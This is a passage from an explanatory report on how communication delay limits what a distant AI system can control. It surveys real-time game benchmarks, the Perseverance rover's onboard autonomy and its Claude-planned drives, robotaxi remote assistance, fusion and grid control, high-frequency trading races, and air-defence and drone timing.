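A remote mind could replace the slow model in either system, as long as the fast part stayed at the scene as its local delegate. Its advice would be older because of the extra distance. In AgileThinker, the fast model would read reasoning sent some time earlier about a still older position. Wen and colleagues note that many of the slow model's conclusions stay useful because they concern long-term aims. The remote mind should therefore send advice that holds for many moves, such as "don't enter the narrow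 corridor", rather than "turn left now". The fast model would have to be good enough to turn that advice into moves.

### Training under a running clock

A single model can also learn when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to play versions of Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. As in the Gym, the games advanced after a set number of tokens.

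The training had three parts. First, the model practised in games that kept moving while it reasoned, so thinking too long had consequences. Second, it received each new position as soon as it occurred, even in the middle of its reasoning, and could revise its choice before acting. Third, the researchers gave the model 1,600 tokens per game step at first, then reduced this in stages until the game ran at the speed they wanted.

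At the highest speed, 50 tokens per step, each part raised the share of the available reward that the model earned on the Snake tasks it had trained on. Training in paused games gave 0.02. Practice in moving games raised this to 0.55, new positions during reasoning to 0.60 and the gradual speed-up to 0.85. Most of the gain from the gradual speed-up didn't carry over to a Snake task the model hadn't seen, where the corresponding scores were 0.01, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.60.

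Schneider and colleagues also examined why agents lost. In an unfamiliar Frogger task at the same speed, the model trained in paused games lost every time because it was still reasoning when a car hit it. A model trained with a strict limit on reasoning before each move never ran out of time, but it lost 76 per cent of its games through bad moves and won the other 24 per cent. The model with all three kinds of training won 69 per cent of its games, lost 19 per cent because it was too slow, and lost 12 per cent because it made a bad move.

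As Russell and Wefald's theory would predict, a fixed limit is too long when a car is coming and too short when the road is clear. The new training's advantage over a strict limit disappears when time is plentiful. With 400 tokens per step, the model with the new training won 95 per cent of its games and the model with the strict limit won 97 per cent.

The same study reports less favourable results for AgileThinker, which earned on average only 18 per cent of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks when it used the small model. However, the games allowed between 50 and 400 tokens per step, whereas Wen and colleagues had allowed at least 4,000 and used much larger models. Together, the two results suggest that a fast and a slow model work well as a pair only if they have a reasonable amount of time and the fast model is capable.

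Learning when to stop thinking would help a remote mind little, because it spends so little time thinking. It might gain more from practising with a simulated transit delay, which could teach it to send commands early or to avoid positions that need a quick correction. Schneider and colleagues didn't try this, and they tested only one small model in simple games. Their method also requires control over the speed of the training environment, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real street.

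### Instructions written between games

Pan and colleagues kept the slow model out of the game altogether. Their method, which they call TORSI, uses GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher and Jev as its student. It goes through four steps for each type of game:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks with the clock running, and the software records what it saw, what it did and how late each action was.
2. The teacher studies the failures. It returns to saved positions in paused or slowed games and tries other moves to find out what would have worked.
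3. The teacher drafts instructions, Jev tries them at full speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays ten different tasks with the finished instructions. It keeps them only if its average score is higher than before.

The researchers went through these steps twice and then tested Jev on tasks they hadn't used in the process. Its average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and it improved in all six types of game. The only difference was that Jev had better instructions, such as to release the jump button in Mario before jumping again, or to keep an escape route open in Snake instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev itself didn't change, and the teacher didn't help it during play.

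Practice seems to have been essential. In the first round, instructions written from the recorded failures alone left the average at 13.08, slightly below where it started. Adding only the teacher's experiments gave 14.14, adding only the student's trials gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. The teacher could find a good move in a paused game, but it also needed to know whether Jev could carry it out in time. The versions didn't all have the same amount of practice, which may explain some of the difference.

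It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better timing. Keeping an escape route open would help in a paused game too, and Pan and colleagues give no paused scores for Jev with its new instructions. The number of tasks is also small, and scores can differ widely between sets. Before any teaching, Jev averaged 3.65 on one set of ten Temple tasks and 10.86 on another. The consistent gains across six types of game are better evidence than the exact score in any one.

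The instructions also helped three other models. StartLux 4B improved from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of the gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. StartLux 27B improved from 16.62 to 20.43 despite doing worse in Tetris and Temple. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that took 1.6 seconds per response, gained little and reached only 7.30. Good instructions apparently can't make up for a model that is too slow. None of these models had to apply the instructions to a new type of game.

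Distance would affect TORSI the least of all these remedies, because its teacher thinks between games, when no response is due. A teacher on Mars could experiment on its own copy of the game and send the finished instructions to a student on Earth. Each trial by the student would add a round trip of up to 45 minutes, but this delay matters little if the student can then use the instructions for months.

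The difficulty is getting an accurate copy of the task. In RealtimeBench, the teacher can restart a game from a saved position any number of times, and the rules stay the same. Operators can't rerun yesterday's fault at a power station with a different response, so the teacher would have to practise on a simulation, which may differ from the real plant. If the simulation leaves out a fault, the teacher can't discover the right response to it by experiment, however fast it thinks.

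## Engineering systems in use: spacecraft, vehicles, robots and plants

Engineers who run a Mars rover or a fleet of driverless cars have to choose which decisions to leave to a remote mind, because the world keeps changing while it thinks. Their choices are useful evidence because the machines have met conditions that no simulator included. But the choices are hard to interpret, because a company may keep a decision on board due to cost, law or an unreliable link, even if a remote mind could make it in time. Builders also avoid designs that they expect to fail, so systems in use show which arrangements work but not where the limit is.

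### The daily cycle of a Mars rover

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates it. Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*, explain that the team typically has at most one chance to send commands each sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Space Daily's *A Sol in the Life of a Rover* describes the timetable on Mars. Together, the two accounts give this cycle:

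1. The rover receives its plan in the morning. A complex activity can take thousands of lines of commands.
2. It carries out the plan and sends images and measurements back through spacecraft that orbit Mars.
3. One group on Earth works out what happened.
4. A second group writes, checks and sends the next plan, while a third prepares for the following few sols.

The loop delay for a decision made on Earth is therefore about a day, more than 30 times the longest signal round trip. A planner who thought instantly would save hours of work but would usually still get only one planning cycle per sol. The wait is longer over some weekends and holidays, when the team doesn't make new plans and so sends instructions for several sols at once. In one three-sol plan in early 2022, according to NASA, the rover drove 509.75 metres without intervention from Earth.

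### What the rover decides for itself

People on Earth choose where the rover should go and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, finds a way from one to the next. It uses stereo camera images to build a height map of the ground within 30 metres, then tests which paths across it are safe. The rover's wheels slip, so their rotation is a poor measure of how far it has gone. To track its movement, the rover also follows features on the ground, generally after every metre. A second computer does most of this image processing, so the rover can usually keep moving while it plans.

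AutoNav detects large rocks and steep slopes but can't recognise some other hazards, such as sand, so planners draw "keep-out zones" around these before the drive. Other onboard software picks rocks for one of the rover's instruments to study, which avoids a day's wait for scientists to choose them.

Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distances driven in each mode up to 11 December 2025.

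| What the rover does about hazards | Distance | Share of total | Longest distance in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives around them | 31.9 km | 75% | 403 m |
| Stops in front of them | 0.3 km | 0.6% | 39 m |
| Follows the path from Earth regardless | 9.9 km | 23% | 93 m |

The team also says that the rover has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, but this is a looser measure. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) counts a drive as autonomous if the rover maps the terrain, even when it doesn't use the map and follows the path sent from Earth. Drives that followed the path from Earth in this way made up 15 per cent of the distance by September 2024, so 75 per cent is the better figure for how much of the driving the rover steers itself.

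Planners choose the driving mode to suit the ground, so the difference between 403 and 93 metres isn't a fair test of AutoNav. The pace of the whole mission is better evidence. In May 2025, Perseverance passed the total distance driven by the older Curiosity rover, having covered it three times as fast. Maimone and colleagues credit this partly to the computing that makes autonomous driving possible and partly to a plan that allows long drives between sampling sites.

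### When the local delegate needs help

The rover drives well on its own until it meets ground that its instructions don't suit. In 2024, AutoNav was set too cautiously to find a way through one rocky area, so people spent two months guiding the rover through it. Once the rover reached an old river valley and could use AutoNav again, it covered 1.1 km in nine drives.

Later that year, Perseverance came to a 75-metre stretch so featureless that its cameras had nothing to track. The software stopped two drives because it couldn't measure the rover's progress. Planners then changed the rule to require only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. On the next drive, the measurements failed for the first 26 metres and then recovered. The planners could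 judge when a safety rule was too strict, which the software couldn't do, and they could take days to decide because the rover was safe while it stood still. Perseverance's small helicopter, Ingenuity, couldn't stop in mid-air to wait for instructions, so it had to keep itself balanced throughout each flight.

The team has also moved the task of correcting the rover's position from Earth to Mars. On long drives, small errors in the rover's estimate of its position could add up to 35 metres. It might then stop early because its position was too uncertain to rule out a hazard. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, where experts matched it to images from orbit and sent back the correct position, which could take a day or more. In February 2026, the rover began matching the images itself. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that this takes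 about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 cm.

An infinitely fast mind on Earth could not match those two minutes, since a signal takes at least 6.2 minutes to reach Mars and return. Yet the rover's computer is slow by modern standards. It uses a type of processor found in mid-2010s smartphones, and the rover originally carried it to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Radiation has damaged some of its memory, so the software avoids the faulty parts and the rover accepts a position only if repeated calculations agree.

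Engineers on Earth still help the rover, but they do so before the drive. They tested the method on 264 previous stops, and it found the right position every time. They also sent the rover a detailed map of about a square kilometre in December 2025, weeks before it needed one. JPL says that operators can now command drives of potentially unlimited distance, but a rover that leaves the mapped area or meets unmarked sand could still need help from Earth.

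### Routes planned with Claude

In December 2025, an AI model took over part of the planners' job. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports two drives whose waypoints came from Anthropic's Claude. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude worked on Earth from orbital images and slope data. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then plotted a continuous path between them. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

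Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. JPL describes the route as made without input from human route planners, but Anthropic says that engineers made minor changes when they reviewed it. For example, pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers planned that part of the route more precisely.

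Claude never steered the rover. Mars was 362 million km away at the time, so a signal took about 40 minutes to make the round trip. Since the rocks don't move, someone on Earth could in principle have used the move-and-wait strategy from the early robot-arm experiments. Approving every metre this way would have made the second drive take nearly seven days of uninterrupted contact, whereas it took two and a half hours with AutoNav steering.

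According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. That would save work, but it wouldn't give the rover a second set of commands each sol. It could increase the distance driven if planners are too busy to use every opportunity, or if an AI system can plan on days when they are off duty. Two drives are too few to show how often either happens. The demonstration shows that a general AI model can produce a usable route under review, but not that its routes are better or safer, because no one drove the rover along a human planner's route for comparison.

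### What remote staff may do for a robotaxi

A car in traffic has much less time to react than a rover, but the people who help it can be much closer. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff assist driverless vehicles. The answers describe a division of labour similar to the one on Mars. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, may give a truck information or advice about situations such as an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

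At Motional, a car that meets something unusual typically stops and proposes a plan, which a staff member can approve or replace. The car then checks its surroundings again and goes ahead only if the way is clear. In an example from Waymo's letter to the senator, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The advice was out of date by the time the car came to use it, but this did no harm because the car had a current view of the road.

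The table combines figures from the companies' letters with others from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office on the investigation. Latency here means the time a signal takes in one direction, including any video processing.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Stated one-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
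| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or, as a last resort, drive slowly | None given |
| Waymo | Advise, or prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Give guidance | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Its overseas staff work in the Philippines, about 11,000 km from California. Light in a straight fibre would cover that distance in about 55 milliseconds, so most of the 250 milliseconds comes from other causes, such as mobile networks, video processing and indirect cable routes. Senator Markey's office treats the longer overseas delay as evidence against Waymo's claim that network quality matters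 more than distance. Both have a point, because distance probably explains much of the difference between the two Waymo figures but only a small part of either figure.

People's thinking time adds more delay than distance does. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the time a person needs to look and respond. If the total is 5 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres before the advice arrives. If a remote mind in the United States could think instantly, the only delay would be the signal's round trip of roughly 0.3 seconds, in which the car would travel about 4 metres. Putting that mind in the Philippines instead would add only about 3 metres. A faster remote mind would help a robotaxi far more than it would help Perseverance. Emergency braking would still have to stay in the car, because even 4 metres is too far if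 a child runs into the road.

### Why the car keeps the steering

Tesla and Waymo allow small exceptions. In its letter, Tesla says staff can take temporary control of a vehicle after every other option has failed. They must start from a standstill, the system checks the quality of the connection first, and the top speed is 10 mph (16 km/h). This is close to the 20 km/h limit that researchers suggested after the 5G remote-driving test. Waymo has a tool that lets trained staff prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. In half a second, a car moves less than half a metre at 2 mph and about 2.2 metres at 10 mph, so a late command does much less harm than it would at normal traffic speeds.

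Delay is only one reason for these restrictions. A mobile connection can fail, as can a military drone's link when an enemy jams it, and a car that depended on a distant driver would then have nobody in control. Aurora also says the lack of remote steering protects against hackers, who can't take over controls that don't accept remote commands. Continuous remote driving would also cost more, because it would need one person for each moving car. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Lawmakers and regulators also care about who counts as the driver, which gives companies a reason to describe their staff as advisers. It isn't possible to tell from the letters how much each reason mattered, and the companies had an obvious interest in making their cars sound independent.

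All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo's small staff doesn't prove that requests are rare. If each request took 10 seconds, 70 people working around the clock could answer about 4.2 million a week, slightly more than one for every mile Waymo's cars drove. The real number may be far lower. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies, which means many requests don't need remote help at all.

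The firms say that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office doubts this because the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. It isn't clear whether the assistant saw an outdated picture or made a mistake. Either way, the case points to a weakness in the design. A car can check for itself whether a cyclist is in the way, but it is much less able to check the answer when it asks about something it didn't understand. A faster remote mind would make this kind of error less likely only if it used the extra time to be more accurate.

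No federal standard limits the latency of remote assistance, and Senator Markey's office found no research that identifies a dangerous level. The office cites a finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but this is weak evidence about staff who only answer questions. May Mobility's worst delay is more than three times its shortest typical one, so a standard based on averages would miss the slowest replies. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set rules for latency and for where remote staff may work.

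### Large and small models in one robot

A robot that uses a large AI model has a similar problem even when the model is in the same building. The model may need a substantial fraction of a second to interpret a scene, but a robot hand closing around an egg needs new commands much more often. The largest version of RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, had 55 billion parameters and ran on cloud computers. It gave a robot arm one to three commands a second, which is enough to move a can across a table but too slow to catch a falling one.

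Newer designs divide the work, as AgileThinker did in the game experiments. Helix, a system the robot company Figure described in 2025, runs entirely on the robot. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. A smaller model, with 80 million parameters, uses the latest interpretation to move the robot's upper body 200 times a second. The small model can therefore correct a slipping grip about 20 times between updates from the large one.

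Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, also from 2025, ran a large model in the cloud and a small one on the robot. The robot took about a quarter of a second to respond to an observation, but each response contained a short series of movements, so the arm still received 50 commands a second. The arm can move smoothly this way, but it reacts late if someone bumps the table. Cloud computing allows a larger model and a lighter robot, while on-board computing avoids network delays and keeps working if the connection fails. The best choice depends on how often the scene changes unexpectedly, so results from a tidy kitchen may not apply to a building site.

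### Fusion plasmas and power grids

Some industrial processes are too fast for any distant controller. A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that holds a hot gas, or plasma, in place with magnetic fields. In the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, engineers stretch the plasma into a tall, unstable shape, and without constant correction it would drift into the wall. In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the machine's magnetic coils directly, issuing new commands 10,000 times a second.

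At that rate, a command is due every 100 microseconds. Light in fibre can travel 10 km and back in that time, so even a controller that computed instantly couldn't respond to a measurement before the next command was due if it were more than 10 km away. The researchers did the slow work of training the network beforehand, in a simulator that could have been anywhere. They made the trained network small enough to run beside the machine, where it could respond in time.

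In 2024, a Princeton-led team used a similar method on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid tearing instabilities, which can end a plasma abruptly. Its model could predict them up to 300 milliseconds ahead, giving the controller more warning than in the earlier work. In principle, that is long enough for a signal to cross the United States and return several times. A distant controller might therefore help to avoid the instabilities, provided a local controller still held the plasma in position.

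Power grids divide control by time in the same way. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a nearby device called a protective relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Many relays detect the fault in a few hundredths of a second, using settings that engineers worked out well in advance. Some relays compare the current at the two ends of a line, so they need a signal from the other end. On a 100 km line, that signal takes about half a millisecond each way, which is fast enough to be useful.

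Grid operators make slower decisions from a central control room. Their computers typically adjust power stations every few seconds to balance supply and demand, and many grids revise the output of each station every five minutes. An instant mind on the Moon could take part in the five-minute revisions, since its 2.6-second delay would be less than 1 per cent of the interval, but that delay is too long for it to replace the relay.

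### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put computers for AI in orbit, where solar panels can be in sunlight almost all the time. In 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a proposal to train and run AI models on groups of satellites carrying its AI chips at an altitude of about 650 km. When a model is trained on many chips, the chips must exchange huge amounts of data, so the design keeps the satellites within about a kilometre of one another.

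A signal takes about 4.3 milliseconds to reach a satellite 650 km directly overhead and return, less than many trips across a terrestrial network. The height of the orbit therefore wouldn't prevent a computer there from answering questions or even advising a robotaxi. Continuous contact is harder, because a satellite that low passes out of range of any one ground station within minutes. Its messages then have to travel through other satellites or stations, which makes the delay longer and less predictable. A long training run can tolerate this, because it needs little from the ground once its data are on board. For work that needs quick replies, the route and reliability of the link would matter more than the altitude.

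## Systems in use against rivals: trading, air defence and cyber defence

In a contested task, a rival may act while a system waits for advice, a risk that a rover stopped in front of a rock doesn't face. Stock trading gives the best measurements of how short a delay can decide the outcome, because exchanges time messages to the microsecond, a millionth of a second. The evidence from air defence and computer security is less precise, but mistakes there do more harm.

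### How a quote goes stale

Trading firms post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. Most exchanges handle incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Latency arbitrage means trading against a quote that public news has just made out of date. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame it on the design of the market. With invented prices, it works like this:

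1. A share is worth £10.00. A firm offers to buy it for £9.99 and to sell it for £10.01.
2. Public news, often a price change on another exchange, raises the share's value to £10.06.
3. The firm sends a message to cancel its old offer. At the same moment, its rivals send orders to buy at £10.01.
4. The exchange processes the messages one by one. If a rival's order comes first, the rival gains 5 pence and the firm loses 5 pence.

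All the firms may have the same news and the same equipment. With *N* equally fast firms, including the one that posted the quote, that firm loses the race with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 90 per cent of the time if there are ten. It therefore needs a wider spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, to make up for these losses. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, gives the condition that fixes the spread *s* when jumps in value have size *J*:

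λ_invest × *s*/2 = λ_jump × Pr(*J* > *s*/2) × E(*J* − *s*/2 | *J* > *s*/2).

The left side is the firm's income from ordinary investors, who arrive at rate λ_invest and each pay half the spread. The right side is what traders can gain from stale quotes when jumps arrive at rate λ_jump. If every jump is 6 pence and investors arrive five times as often as jumps, the spread is 2 pence. Five investors each pay 1 penny, and the winner of the next race collects the 5 pence.

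In HFTBench, the trading simulation that Kang and colleagues used to test AI models, a slower agent got a slightly worse price. In a race for a stale quote, however, only the fastest firm profits, so firms pay a great deal for tiny gains in speed. According to Chicago Booth Review (2013), the telecoms company Spread Networks reportedly spent $300 million on an 825-mile cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Companies report their earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, as Budish points out, so saving 3 milliseconds can hardly help anyone judge a company's prospects. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm has to invest in speed to avoid losses but has no lead once all the others have invested too.

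### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data record completed trades and successful cancellations, but not failed attempts by traders who lost a race. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used data that included these failures, with about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, covering the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The exchange recorded when each message reached the outer edge of its network, after which the sender could no longer speed it up.

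They counted a set of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

1. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
2. They were either all trying to trade, or some were trying to trade while others tried to cancel.
3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. The second participant's message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first.

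For the fourth condition, the researchers added the exchange's processing time for the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they observed, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median gap was 46 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for each share but accounted for 22 per cent of the value traded. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange.

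The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17 per cent. They put the total at stake at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close in time two messages must be to count as a race. The timings are more certain. Light travels only 1 to 2 km through fibre in 5 to 10 microseconds, so a trader across town could lose a race because of the cable's length alone.

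### Putting the computer beside the exchange

Traders reduce delay through co-location, which means renting space for their own computers in or near the exchange's data centre. In an example from Markets Media, a European firm that wants to trade quickly on Nasdaq puts a server as close as possible to Nasdaq's. *IGN Colocation US Technical Specifications* (2026) shows that ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, still sells such space at its data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey. US regulators require exchanges to offer the space on fair, non-discriminatory and transparent terms, according to an official quoted in ITPro Today's *SEC Scrutinizing Proximity Colo Business*.

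The co-located server is a local delegate. People or AI systems elsewhere can spend months on its instructions, but it has to apply them without consulting anyone. Faster thinking during the race would gain very little. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, measured market data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and found that a well-designed receiver updates its record of the market in about 1 microsecond. Going from incoming data to outgoing order takes a few microseconds to a few tens of microseconds. If a local server needs 30 microseconds, then by the break-even rule even an infinitely fast rival can be at most 3 km farther away by fibre to keep up.

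Delay also depends on which data feed a trader uses. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) compares traders who buy data directly from US exchanges with those who use the official combined feed. Direct buyers saw a price change within tens of microseconds. Users of the combined feed waited about 1,128 microseconds in a sample from 2015 and 2016, although that feed has since become faster. A trader with the best-placed server in the building could therefore still lose trades to rivals who buy data directly.

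According to *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015), traders would rather have a connection that is faster than everyone else's than one that never fails. A trader whose link drops for a minute mostly loses some chances to make money, but the operator of a remotely driven car couldn't accept such an interruption in exchange for speed.

### Between two exchanges

When a trade depends on prices in two distant cities, no single place is close to both. Light needs at least 3.94 milliseconds to travel the 1,180 km or so between CME and the exchanges in New Jersey, so a trader at either end sees the distant price at least that much later than the local one.

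Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, showed that the best place to coordinate such trades can lie between the exchanges. Suppose two related prices drift apart and then return towards their usual relationship, at rates *a*ₓ and *a*ᵧ. For brief, sharp price movements of similar size in opposite directions, the best fraction of the way from exchange *x* to exchange *y* is

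*a*ᵧ/(*a*ₓ + *a*ᵧ).

The best location for a system trading between exchanges *x* and *y* is the midpoint if prices at both return to their average at the same rate. If prices at *y* return three times as fast, the best location is three-quarters of the way to *y*, because opportunities there disappear sooner. The researchers calculated the best location for every pair of 52 exchanges. City A.M.'s *The optimal locations for HFT systems* places the one for New York and London off the coast of Newfoundland, and many others are also at sea.

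The result is less useful than the map suggests. As Wissner-Gross and Freer acknowledge, a message from the midpoint reaches each exchange no sooner than a price could have travelled from that exchange to the midpoint and back. Two computers, one at each exchange, could therefore carry out any plan that the midpoint computer could follow, as long as their owner had arranged it in advance. The midpoint computer still has two advantages. It can prove to both exchanges that the two trades offset each other, which reduces the money a trader must hold in reserve, and it can change its plan in response to both prices. These advantages probably would not cover the cost of a data centre on a barge.

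### What a distant trader can still win

A trader in London who watches a New York share over fibre sees each price at least 28 milliseconds late, about 600 times the median gap between winner and loser in the London races. Insight would not help this trader catch a stale quote. But some price differences last much longer. Wissner-Gross and Freer cite research on shares listed in two countries, where a price gap typically takes one to five days to halve. If it halves in a day, only about 2 per cent of it disappears during the longest signal round trip to Mars. A mind on Mars could profit if it noticed a gap that everyone on Earth had missed or misjudged.

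To profit, a mind on Mars would have to be right about something that local traders were wrong about. Once they see the same opportunity, trading on it becomes a race, and the mind on Mars loses. A distant trader's best chances are therefore in questions that take a lot of thought, such as what a company will earn in five years, or in writing better instructions for the server at the exchange. Budish counts skilled people as perhaps the most important expense in the speed race, even though no person can act within 46 microseconds.

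### How long air defenders have

For air defence, the table compares the time before an incoming missile hits with human decision times. It assumes a sea-skimming missile travelling at 900 metres a second and a ship's radar 20 metres up, which can first detect the missile at about 28 km. The other entries are typical published values.

| Threat | Time before impact | Human decision that fits | Left after a round trip to the Moon |
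|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile in range of the ship's last-resort gun, 2 km away | 2.2 s | A reflex | None |
| Rocket fired from Gaza at the nearby town of Sderot | About 15 s | One ten-second judgement | About 12 s |
| Anti-ship missile as it comes over the horizon | 31 s | Two or three ten-second judgements | 28 s |
| Ballistic missile fired from a submarine | 10–15 min | A short discussion | Nearly all |
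| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About 30 min | A hurried conference | Nearly all |

The defenders have less time than this to think, because their interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose it also flies at 900 metres a second and must hit the missile 10 km from the ship. The missile reaches that point 20 seconds after it appears, and the interceptor takes 11 seconds to get there. That leaves 9 seconds to detect the missile, decide and launch. A person who needs ten seconds would be too slow, but a mind on the Moon that decided instantly would have more than 6 seconds to spare, provided the link held and the ship's sensors gave it a clear enough picture.

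When a missile is 2 seconds from hitting a ship, only a machine on board can respond. Crews can switch the Phalanx gun to an automatic mode in which it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. They make the important decision beforehand, when they judge whether anything friendly might fly towards the ship.

On Earth, signal delay alone would rarely rule out using a distant mind. A round trip through 10,000 km of fibre takes 0.1 seconds. The missile travels 90 metres in that time, and the gun's shells need more than a second to reach a target 1.5 km away. But a warship at sea has no fibre connection, and an enemy trying to sink it has a strong reason to attack its radio links first.

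### Jamming and drones

Jamming can be much worse than the delay from distance, because it can stop a message from arriving at all. In Ukraine, both sides fly small explosive drones whose pilots watch through an on-board camera. Jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target, when the pilot needs it most. Flying low makes this worse because hills and buildings block the signal.

Developers have responded by letting the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the on-board computer follows it for the last part of the flight. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that such navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Those figures come from the battlefield rather than a controlled trial. Units may have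 used the better drones on easier targets or given them to better pilots, so guidance alone could account for a smaller improvement.

Both armies have also used drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot keeps control to the end, and a signal's round trip through 20 km of fibre takes a fifth of a millisecond. These drones show that the problem with radio was the link's reliability, not the signal's travel time.

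In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries, combining remote control with on-board guidance. One base was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The service said that people controlled the drones remotely, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. This is the attacker's own account, and it doesn't include the number of drones that needed this fallback.

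Larger drones had a similar division of labour long before AI could fly them. American crews in Nevada flew Reaper drones over Afghanistan by satellite, with a delay of a second or more between moving the stick and seeing the result. The delay was tolerable for circling at altitude but dangerous near a runway, so a second crew at the airfield handled take-offs and landings over a direct radio link. The air force later automated take-offs and landings.

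### Boyd's loop

Many military writers explain the value of speed through the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means using experience and existing beliefs to make sense of what one has observed. A side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent can respond to the previous change. The opponent then responds to a situation that has already passed, much as one of Adams's students at Stanford steered left when the road had turned right.

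Distance lengthens the observe and act steps. For a mind on the Moon, each loop takes at least 2.6 seconds, so a local opponent who finishes a loop in one second can act twice before the distant mind's first response arrives. By Boyd's argument, the local side would have the advantage in a dogfight, while the faster thinker would have it in a campaign where each loop takes days.

Boyd drew on the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots defeated many MiG-15s even though the MiG climbed faster. He credited the F-86's better view and its powered controls, which let pilots switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another. But many of the American pilots were also more experienced, and later research put the ratio of victories far below the ten to one that the air force had claimed. The example fits his theory but does not show how much the faster switching contributed.

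During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Pentagon's Defense Science Board. Slower crews might have let some through. But Patriot batteries also killed three allied airmen when they shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Between those dates, a US Air Force pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired a missile at a Patriot radar, without killing anyone.

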